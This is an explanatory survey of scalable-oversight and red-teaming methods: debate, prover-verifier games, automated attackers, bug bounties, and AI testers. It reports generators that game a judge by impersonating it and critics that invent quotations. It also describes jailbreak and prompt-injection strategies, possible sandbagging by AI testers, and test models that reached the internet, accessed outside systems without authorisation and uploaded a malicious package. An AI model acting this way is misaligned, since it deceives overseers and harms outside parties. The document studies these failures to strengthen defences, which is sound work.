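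Suppose two debaters are asked whether a certain 617-digit number is prime. The number is the product of two large primes, and a fast test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. To argue that the number is prime, a dishonest debater divides the range in which a factor could lie into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains one. Both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false, but to identify a false one, the honest debater would have to factor the number, which no known method can do at this size. After six rounds of dividing by ten, there are a million intervals, and a guess has about two chances in a million of hitting a false claim.

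Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor proves little. The physics arguments were harder to expose. To build one, the dishonest debater repeatedly picks a relevant subclaim that would support its answer but has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. After enough repetitions, it is either defending something true or has collected several false assumptions that together imply its answer.

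The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because an honest one can look the same as an obfuscated one, in which almost every step is correct. A dishonest debater can also claim that an honest argument has a flaw somewhere. If an argument needs 100 independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to overturn it.

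*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces protocols in which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more. However, the debaters must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, so they can't save work by expanding only the disputed part.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

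Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the shortcut by no longer requiring anyone to find the flaw. A prover answers the question, and an estimator states how likely the answer is to be right. Each round then works like this:

1. The prover states whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
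2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. A program draws a true or false value for each subclaim from these probabilities and works out whether the current claim would hold. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
4. The prover picks one subclaim to be the claim in the next round.

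In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw. The prover's reward is $a(z-p)$, multiplied by a weight that grows from round to round. Here $p$ is the estimator's earlier probability, $z$ is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if not, and $a$ is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's.

Suppose a dishonest prover's answer depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives the answer itself a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 0.9, which is consistent because it expects exactly one to fail. The prover picks a subclaim, bets that 0.9 is too low, and a person checks it. Nine times out of ten the prover gains 0.1, and once in ten it loses 0.9, so its expected reward is

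$$0.9\times 0.1 - 0.1\times 0.9 = 0$$

The prover gains nothing from obfuscation, even though the estimator never found the flaw. The prover also misses a starting reward it would have received if its answer had matched the estimator's.

The main theorem has two parts. An honest prover can secure an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any estimator, where $d$ is the depth of the debate and $\rho$ measures how fragile the argument is. Against any given prover, some estimator with only moderately more computing power can hold the average payoff to

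$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where a smaller $\eta$ costs the estimator more computation. The prover therefore does best by answering correctly. The guarantee applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other gives its best response. Here the prover commits first.

The honest prover's payoff depends on the assumptions that it can answer every subclaim in its own argument and that the argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $s$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho s$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Critical flaws would have to affect a quarter of the supporting studies before the majority disappeared, so $\rho = 4$. In a proof whose ten steps are all necessary, $\rho = 10$, because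 at least one step could be wrong every time even if each step is wrong only 10% of the time.

The difference affects how much training is necessary, because the number of debates before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$. At a depth of four, that is 256 for the drug and 10,000 for the proof. Checking one of ten subclaims at random in each round would also take about 10,000, so the protocol doesn't reduce the number of debates for arguments where every step must hold. It also rejects some honest arguments, because it can't distinguish an unstable true argument from an obfuscated false one. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell them apart, but this protocol only prevents the false one from winning.

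The conditions for the equilibrium guarantee are strict. To ensure that the prover is wrong on fewer than 5% of questions with $\rho = 4$ and $d = 4$, both assumptions must hold on all but about one question in 100,000, and training must come similarly close to equilibrium. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but constructing it by the proof's procedure requires the true answers, so developers can't simply run it. The bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per round, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, but they report no experiments. They also treat the human judgement in the last round as the truth, so if people are consistently wrong about some kind of claim, the prover must also be wrong to win.

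The stability condition is easy to get wrong. The original theorem defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its proof did not hold. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and joined the paper for its July 2026 revision.

### Training answers that are easy to check

In a prover-verifier game, unlike the contests described so far, the judge, called the verifier, is also trained. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reward the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly and the prover for getting it to answer yes, whether or not that is correct. The aim is a verifier that the right evidence can always convince when the correct answer is yes, and that no evidence can convince when it is no.

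Whether an equilibrium has these properties depends on who commits first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn to use any information in its messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier commits to a rule before it sees the question, every equilibrium gives the desired result. If both choose at once, there is also a bad equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover, because neither side can establish a useful form of evidence alone.

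Anil and colleagues tested the idea on small images containing a red or blue plus sign. The verifier could see only part of each image, so the prover sent it a message with the location to look at. They then froze the verifier and searched for messages that would fool it. At least 99% of the claims it accepted were still true. A verifier trained with a cooperative prover rejected none of the false claims, because its training had never required it to check the prover's messages.

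Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the method to language models solving grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. One model played both a helpful and a "sneaky" prover, and a much smaller one was the verifier. Each round had three steps:

1. The verifier trained on a balanced mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, learning to score the correct ones higher.
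2. The prover trained by reinforcement learning. In the helpful role it earned reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier.
3. Both models went back to their starting weights, and the researchers added the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training mixture.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover took longer to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate sneaky provers to attack the finished verifiers. After the initial round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps when the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by training computation. At a thousandth of the size, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until the fourth round. Verifiers much smaller than that, or as large as the prover, did not work well.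 A very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions, and a prover may more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size.

Human contractors also checked solutions, with 45 seconds to decide whether each was correct. As the models' training went on, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately, although the test of sneaky solutions had design flaws. A model trained only to get the right answer wrote longer and longer solutions, which became largely unintelligible while the answers stayed correct.

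The final helpful prover wrote solutions that were as easy to check as the starting model's and were correct far more often, but it was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. A developer could avoid it by having one model solve the problem and another explain the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tests this by training a translator to rewrite a fixed solver's solutions so they are easier to check. The rewritten solutions appeared easier to follow with no loss of accuracy, but nobody has yet measured whether people check them more reliably.

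Training the verifier on known answers corrects the biases that the sneaky prover finds. The need for known answers limits the method, because the tasks that most need outside checking often have none.

### What happens when weaker judges watch debates

Most experiments on debate have left the models untrained and measured whether hearing both sides helps a judge, with mixed results. Akbir Khan and others (2024) found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a story hidden from the judge. Zachary Kenton and others (2024) found smaller and less consistent benefits on mathematics, coding and logic when the debaters were stronger than the judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) trace the mixed results partly to what the judge could see. When the judge can see the whole problem, debate has to make up for a lack of ability rather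 than information, as it would for someone overseeing a more capable model.

Elasky and colleagues studied this harder case with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The table shows how much adding the critic raised the judge's F1 score, in percentage points. The score is averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

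| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |

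The last two changes were not statistically significant, and the first fell to +7.3 with a simpler prompt. A debater that solves more problems than the judge isn't enough to make debate help. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did much less checking of its own after seeing the critic's argument. Because there were only five pairs and both conditions failed together, it's hard to know how much each one matters.

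Where debate worked, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected about as many correct ones as before. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied judges who start with a mistaken belief. They asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their experiments included 507 people in total. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after people heard from a single consultant.

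This is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The comparison with consultancy also gave debate an advantage, because the consultant had to argue for the false statement half the time. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that improvement, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant.

Model judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Using several judges helped people more than models. Weighting people's votes raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining model judges improved accuracy significantly. In panels of similar models, correct minorities abandoned their answers more often than incorrect minorities corrected theirs. Diverse panels showed the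 reverse, so developers who use a panel should choose different models and collect their votes before any discussion.

### Training models through debate

A judge that does well on ordinary debates may fail once the debaters train to win. The best evidence on this comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The model wrote solutions as the generator and argued against them as the critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

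In the baseline, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Nearly a third of the way through training, these comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions, and later in almost all of them. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer, and the generator did not develop these tricks.

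Peak accuracy on held-back problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% in the baseline. Training directly on the right answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. Accuracy also stayed near its peak under debate, which matters more in practice because a developer without an answer key can't see when the baseline's accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the right moment.

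The critic also needed training, since preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, letting the generator answer the critique helped make up for the loss. This extra turn had made no difference with the normal judge.

Debate moved some of the reward hacking from the generator to the critic. Without a word limit, critics wrote increasingly long objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but leaves critics less room to explain a subtle error. Against the weakened judge, critics invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

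The critic's rewards push it to attack correct solutions. When a solution is correct, the critic earns reward only from votes that the judge gets wrong. About three solutions in four are correct, so most of the critic's practice consists of attacking right answers. A critic told to confirm correct solutions ended up quibbling just as much as one told to attack. Irving and colleagues' rules let both debaters give the same answer, so neither has to argue against the truth. But allowing draws in the DeepMind experiments did not improve on the baseline. Kenton and colleagues instead used the known answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, but the critic improved only slowly.

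It is unclear whether training came near an equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues tested generators against critics from slightly earlier and later in the same run, and found little consistent improvement in either after about 40% of training. They saw no clear cycles, but comparing nearby checkpoints could miss a slow one. The critic rarely conceded by the end, so even if play had settled, it had not reached the honest equilibrium that Irving and colleagues hoped for, although the generator stayed accurate.

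Another group, led by Wells, ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a different outcome. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton's group suspects that the problems were too easy for the starting model, which led Wells's group to restrict the model's reasoning. In both experiments the generator improved while the critic found ways to exploit the judge, so the main disagreement is over how well a developer can contain the critic.

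Both used mathematics, where a mistake is usually definite and easy to point to. It may be harder for a critic to prove that a summary is slanted, and easier for a persuasive generator to deny it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) show that before relying on the method, a developer would also have to establish that the model has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors.

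### Choosing between a contest and direct red-teaming

Direct red-teaming is the better choice when a log or a test can show whether an attack worked. A debate about whether invoices leaked would replace a reliable record with an argument. A contest is more useful for catching a wrong answer that nobody can check directly, such as the number of complaints in the archive, if a critic can point to specific evidence that the judge can check.

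Before setting up a debate, the developer can try it on a sample of questions with known answers. For the archive, the developer might count the complaints in fifty batches of messages by hand, then ask the assistant, a critic and the judge about each batch. A debate is unlikely to help if the critic recognises wrong counts no better than the judge does alone, or if the judge repeats the critic's objections without opening the messages. If the critic does better than the judge, starting with a single critique takes the least work, and a reply from the assistant is worth adding only if the judge is too weak to reach the right answer without it.

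Using the contest for training requires more caution than using it to check finished answers, because training gives both sides many chances to learn what sways the judge. The DeepMind results support training the critic alongside the generator and limiting the length of the critic's objections. The developer should also keep scoring the judge on the hand-counted batches throughout the run, because the rewards alone won't show whether the judge has started to side with wrong answers. When many known answers are available for training but none will be available once the system is in use, a prover-verifier game has an advantage because the verifier can learn from its mistakes during training.

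A contest also makes the judge a new target for direct red-teaming. An attacker can try to get the judge to accept a count known to be wrong, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their separately trained sneaky provers. In the email case, the stranger might even influence the debate, since a message that either side quotes from the archive could contain instructions for the judge.

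## Finding varied attacks with people and with models

Whether the target is the email assistant or a judge, red-teaming can reveal only the failures that some attacker goes looking for. An attacker that earns reward only for success has no reason to look widely. Suppose it knows two ways to make the assistant leak invoices. A fake notice from the IT department works 40% of the time and a fake supplier query 30%. If the attacker sends the notice with probability $p$, its expected reward is

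$$0.4p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.1p$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. Training therefore pushes it towards sending nothing but IT notices, although the developer needs to hear about both. Even if the two tactics worked equally well, the attacker would probably settle on one. An early run of luck with IT notices makes it send more of them, and it then has fewer chances to find out that supplier queries work too.

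By contrast, Beutel and colleagues note that a model given a few examples but no training in writing attacks produces varied attacks that seldom succeed.

### Separating the goal from the attack

Beutel and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried in 2024 to get variety from prompting and effectiveness from training. Their method divides the work:

1. **Generate goals.** A language model writes a long list of things an attacker might want. One prompt gives two examples and asks for 200 more. Each goal has an instruction, such as persuading the user to exercise daily, and a criterion for checking the reply, such as "urges daily exercise". The researchers also had a model convert an existing collection of human attacks into goals and criteria.
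2. **Train an attacker to reach them.** The attacker receives a goal and a weak example of an attack. After the defender replies, another model answers a yes-or-no question built from the criterion, and the probability it gives to "yes" is the reward. For unsafe content, the reward is the average of this probability and a moderation classifier's score, so 0.9 on the criterion and 0.3 from the classifier earns 0.6. A further term rewards the attacker for staying close to the example.
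3. **Reward new approaches.** The attacker makes several attempts in a row and sees its earlier ones. It earns most for an attack that succeeds and differs from those it has already tried.

The goals do not need to work as attacks, because the training in step 2 makes them effective. Writing a criterion for each goal also works well for prompt injection, because no single classifier could recognise everything a stranger might want an assistant to do.

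Step 3 was necessary because the attacker could pursue many goals in the same way. With only the first two steps, the attacks scored well on standard measures of diversity, but Beutel and colleagues saw the attacker relying on a small set of tactics. In the email case, it might try to forward the invoices, cancel a meeting and copy all future mail to an outside address, but disguise every attempt as an IT notice. They therefore built a measure that compares the style or tactics of attacks, and they report considerably more variety than with earlier general methods.

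### Curiosity rewards and grids

In 2024, Zhang-Wei Hong and others proposed a simpler change called curiosity-driven red-teaming. The attacker gets a bonus for prompts that differ from its earlier ones in wording or meaning, and nobody has to write a list of goals. The size of the bonus is hard to choose.

The example with two tactics shows why. Suppose we subtract from each attempt's reward $\lambda$ times the share of recent attempts that used the same tactic. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the attacker settles at 60% IT notices and 40% supplier queries, because both then earn 0.1. If we add a third tactic that never works and raise $\lambda$ to 2, the attacker uses the useless tactic in about 22% of its attempts, because the penalty for repeating the other two outweighs the reward for succeeding. Multiplying success by novelty avoids this, because a failed attack then earns nothing, however unusual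 it is.

Rainbow Teaming, which Mikayel Samvelyan and others published in 2024, uses a grid. The rows might be kinds of harm and the columns styles of attack, and each cell holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. In each step, a program takes a prompt from the grid and has a language model rewrite it to fit a chosen cell. If a judge prefers the new prompt, it replaces the one in that cell. A very successful IT notice can therefore replace other IT notices but not supplier queries, which belong in a different cell. The developer can also see from the grid where the search has found little.

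Someone must choose the grid's rows and columns beforehand, a drawback Beutel and colleagues point out. If nobody includes calendar invitations as a column, the grid can look full even though attacks through them remain untested. A curiosity bonus doesn't need such a list, but it doesn't ensure that the attacker has tried any particular kind of attack.

Both approaches can reward differences that don't matter. An attacker can raise a score based on wording by putting unrelated sentences before the same instruction, and it can fill a cell with a prompt that only looks like the right style. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), which introduced a prompt-injection attacker called RL-Hammer, reports that attackers tend to game diversity objectives in this way. A more useful test is to train a copy of the defender on one attack and see whether another still works. If the same repair stops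 both, the developer can count them as one. This test is too slow to serve as a reward for every attempt, but the developer can run it on a sample.

### Anvil against human testers

Human testers used to have a clear advantage over automated attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), people succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests against defences that reportedly failed less than 10% of the time under automated attack. The gap reflects the rules as well as the attackers' skill, because people could hold a conversation and used about five prompts in each of their 537 recorded jailbreaks, while the automated attacks had a single message.

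By late 2026 the result had reversed, at least for one company's safeguards. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could match the combined findings of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. The goal covered classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company met it in October. Eight bounty questions and three generations of biological-weapons classifiers gave 24 pairings, and the method found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

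Anthropic described the system, Anvil, in mid-November. Anvil runs many Claude sessions in parallel, which attack the target and revise their attempts in response to its replies, according to the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞*, 2026). In one of the human bounties, testers had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three more.

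A result of 23 to 0 with one tie is unlikely to be due to chance, but Anthropic designed, ran and graded the comparison. Anvil's access may also explain part of its lead. It has tools for probing the classifiers' scores, which Anthropic's previous automated attacker lacked. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while the older system completed 75. If the bounty participants saw only the model's replies, they had less information than Anvil, so 24 to 48 hours may understate how long an outsider would need.

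The comparison of strategies is less one-sided. Anthropic's researchers took samples of the human and Anvil attacks and had Claude sort them into 54 groups:

| Who found the strategy | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| Both people and Anvil | 30 |
| Only people | 18 |
| Only Anvil | 6 |

People found 48 of the 54 strategies, and Anvil found 36. Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 that both found. The median score was 0.65 for the strategies that only Anvil found and 0.38 for the 18 that only people found. A developer who dropped the human testers would still lose those 18, a third of the known strategies. They look weaker today, but an attacker may turn to them once the developer has blocked the better ones.

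The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many strategies nobody found. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. With samples of $n_1$ and $n_2$ and an overlap of $m$, the estimate is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{48 \times 36}{30} \approx 58$$

This suggests about four undiscovered strategies, which is almost certainly too few. The formula assumes that Anvil is no more likely to find a strategy that people found than any other, but some strategies are easier for both to find, and researchers can give Anvil known strategies to start from. Both increase the overlap between what people and Anvil find, which lowers the estimate.

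### When a success counts

Anthropic also hired outside experts to try to get its protected models to carry out cyberattacks in a simulated environment. Two teams spent more than 225 hours and sent over 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works across many forbidden requests. The teams did better on individual tasks, trying 22 of the 24 combinations of task and model and reporting success on 11.

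Anthropic disallowed nine of these because its rule required the protected model to carry out every step, and the experts had used a model with weaker or no protections to write or run some of the attack code. Anvil succeeded on all 24, and the first breakthrough took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

The rule is reasonable if the aim is to measure the protected model's safeguards, since otherwise the helper might do all the dangerous work. But a criminal can also use two models. If the helper is publicly available, the nine disallowed attacks are good evidence of what a criminal could achieve, even if they don't show which model was responsible. A developer would do well to report both figures, 2 out of 22 under the strict rule and 11 out of 22 for the attack as a whole.

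In a third set of tests, human experts and Anvil tried to extract a model's hidden reasoning. The experts sent about 102,200 requests before their first substantial leak, and Anvil sent 435. A first success depends a good deal on luck, so it is more persuasive that Anvil found attacks for at least 38 of 76 tasks within 102,200 requests. The worst leaks that the experts and Anvil found were about equally severe.

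Anthropic then measured successive versions of its safeguards in three ways:

| Test | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static: replay fixed attacks | Share of attacks missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Adaptive: Anvil adjusts its attacks | Requests until half the sessions leak, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Adaptive: Anvil adjusts its attacks | Requests until half the sessions leak, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
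| Live traffic | Success rate of extraction, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Live traffic | Success rate of extraction, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The static failure rate fell almost eightyfold, but an adaptive attacker needed only 3 to 3.5 times as many requests. A developer who reported only the static test would have greatly overstated the improvement. The fall in live traffic is encouraging because those attackers were not part of Anthropic's tests. However, Zhidongxi reports that Anthropic made other changes to its protections in the same period and does not credit the whole fall to Anvil.

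### Paying people for useful attacks

Human testers are worth paying if they find strategies that machines miss, but they tend to pursue whatever the rules reward, much as a trained attacker model does. In 2023, at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, more than 2,200 people attacked chatbots from eight companies in 50-minute sessions and earned points for completing set challenges. Short sessions and points favour quick tricks. Bloomberg reported that one student got a chatbot to agree that 9 plus 10 is 21, at first by presenting it as an inside joke. This would count as a success under the rule "make the model state something false", but few developers would learn much from it.

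The 2024 event, described in *To Err is AI* (Sean McGregor and others, 2024), paid cash for documented flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The 495 participants had to show that the model's public documentation needed correcting, and a panel from the model's safety programme decided which reports deserved payment. One strange reply was no longer enough, because the tester had to connect it to something the developer had said about the model. This requirement made each submission more work to write and to judge.

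AI companies tend to set a harder task in their own bounties. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of an unreleased system, and in February 2025 the company also ran a public challenge with HackerOne on similar terms. Paying only for universal jailbreaks discourages testers from submitting one lucky prompt after another.

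Verifying an attack requires a standard that testers can't meet with little effort. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) used eight target questions and compared the replies with those of an undefended model. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody obtained answers to all eight in comparable detail. A tester who knows the eight questions could write eight separate attacks and submit them as one technique, so the adjudicator should hold back a few extra questions. The adjudicator also needs to credit only what the reply adds, because testers can put much of the answer in the prompt and have the model repeat it.

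If a developer paid only for complete success, the 430 hours that produced jailbreaks for four of the eight questions would earn nothing. Even a full $25,000 would come to about $58 an hour. Skilled testers may reasonably decide to spend their time elsewhere, and the developer then never hears about the partial failures. Graded payments fix this but give testers a reason to exaggerate, and a developer who both grades and pays has a reason to play findings down. When Anthropic proposed a way of rating jailbreaks, it acknowledged that the field has no agreed framework for describing their severity. An outside adjudicator with a published scale would make it harder for testers to exaggerate and for developers to downplay.

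Rules on duplicates affect what testers share. If only the first reporter gets paid, testers rush in half-finished attacks to claim priority. If every reporter gets paid, friends can submit the same attack from several accounts. Someone who has found one weakness can also split it into ten reports by changing the wording. The repair test works here too, so if one fix stops all ten attacks, the developer pays for one finding. The tester has to trust the developer about whether one fix was enough and whether somebody else reported the attack earlier. The developer can earn that trust by recording submission times with a third party and showing the earlier report to the adjudicator. Developers should still keep duplicate reports, because an attack that five people find independently in a week is probably within reach of a real attacker.

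### How much access to give

Better access makes testers more productive. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted participants free use of a model for testing. Government testers have received more access. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic gave the American and British AI institutes prototype safeguards, several system configurations and classifier scores. The institutes built an automated system that turned a less effective jailbreak into a universal one.

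Access can also attract the people the safeguards are meant to stop. About 50,000 contractors could use Anthropic's models with the biological-weapons filters off, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, often inadequately. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so nobody reviewed the exchanges the filters would have flagged. Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 someone with dangerous intentions could probably have been hired for a red-teaming role.

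Turning off logging seems to have been the most avoidable mistake. Testers may need the filter to stop blocking, but they can work while it still records. They can also use stand-in questions that test the same classifier without producing dangerous answers, and only a few vetted people need access to the real questions.

### The cost of judging submissions

Language models make it easy to write a convincing report, but they help much less with checking one. If a bounty receives 500 reports, five of them genuine, and each takes two hours to check, the developer spends 1,000 hours, or 200 for every genuine report. A tester can exploit this by sending dozens of speculative reports in the hope that a tired reviewer approves one.

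Bounties for ordinary software have already run into trouble. The developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, ended theirs in January 2026, an event cited in *Ulysses* (2026), a study of automatically generated exploits. Curl's lead developer had long complained about worthless reports, many written with AI. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, paused payouts in April 2026, according to news cited in *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for finding flaws in mobile apps.

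A bounty on a model has an advantage here, because a program can rerun each submitted attack before anyone reads the report. If it runs each attack 20 times against fresh copies of the email assistant and checks the mail log, reviewers only need to see attacks that work at least once. This filter misses about a third of attacks that work 5% of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$), and requiring two successes would miss about three quarters of them. The developer can reduce the volume without charging newcomers a fee by limiting how many open reports each person can have and raising that limit as their reports prove genuine. The developer also has to set a deadline for its own decisions. Otherwise it can quietly fix the flaw while the report is pending and then find that the attack no longer works.

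### Why an AI tester may find nothing

An automated tester can fail to find an attack for reasons unrelated to the target. The most obvious is that the tester's own safeguards stop it. When Anthropic left the safeguards on for the model that ran Anvil, the safeguards blocked up to 97% of sessions, most of them at the first request. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) had one model retrain another to be safer, and they left out biological and medical questions to avoid triggering such safeguards.

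Blocked sessions can distort the results. If safeguards stop 97 of 100 sessions and one of the other three succeeds, the attack success rate is 1% of all sessions but 33% of the sessions in which the tester attacked. Three sessions are too few to make the second figure reliable, so the test has barely begun. Outside researchers who use commercial models will have this problem most often in the areas where a successful attack would do the most harm.

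A tester's results also depend on the model that runs it. Anthropic found that Anvil generally broke through more often when a more capable Claude model ran it. If last year's tester found no successful attacks, that is therefore weak evidence that attackers using this year's models will fail too. The developer should repeat the test when a stronger model becomes available, even if the defender hasn't changed.

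The tester may also do poor work on purpose without saying so, which researchers call sandbagging. Skye and Eam think developers need to make sure that agents don't sandbag safety research, though their experiment didn't test for it. Red-teaming often requires work that looks unethical out of context, so a model trained to avoid harm might be reluctant to do it well. Developers would see an open refusal in the logs, but they could mistake deliberately weak attacks for evidence that the defender is robust.

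Developers can check for this by planting flaws in a copy of the target and counting how many the tester finds under different descriptions of the work. The same proportional drop takes fewer trials to detect when the flaws are easier to find. Suppose a tester finds 16% of the flaws when the work is described as ordinary debugging, but only 10% when it is described as red-teaming. Detecting that drop reliably by the usual statistical standards takes about 490 independent trials under each description. If the flaws are easy enough that the tester finds 80% under the debugging description, the same proportional drop would take it to 50%, and about 36 trials under each description would be enough. Reluctance may not affect easy and hard flaws equally, so the set should also include a few hard ones. Developers can also run a second model from a different company on the same target, although both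 models may share the same reluctance.

### Containing AI testers

Switching off a tester's safeguards keeps its sessions from being blocked but removes a layer of protection if the tester reaches a real system. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards, and that a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left it connected to the internet.

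Stan reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts brought the total to four evaluations, all built by the same partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

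Telling a tester model that its surroundings are simulated is therefore no substitute for isolating it, and may increase the risk, because a model that believes this has a reason to treat a real company's server as part of the exercise. Deliberately giving a model internet access carries a similar risk. In a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet after being given access for a cybersecurity test.

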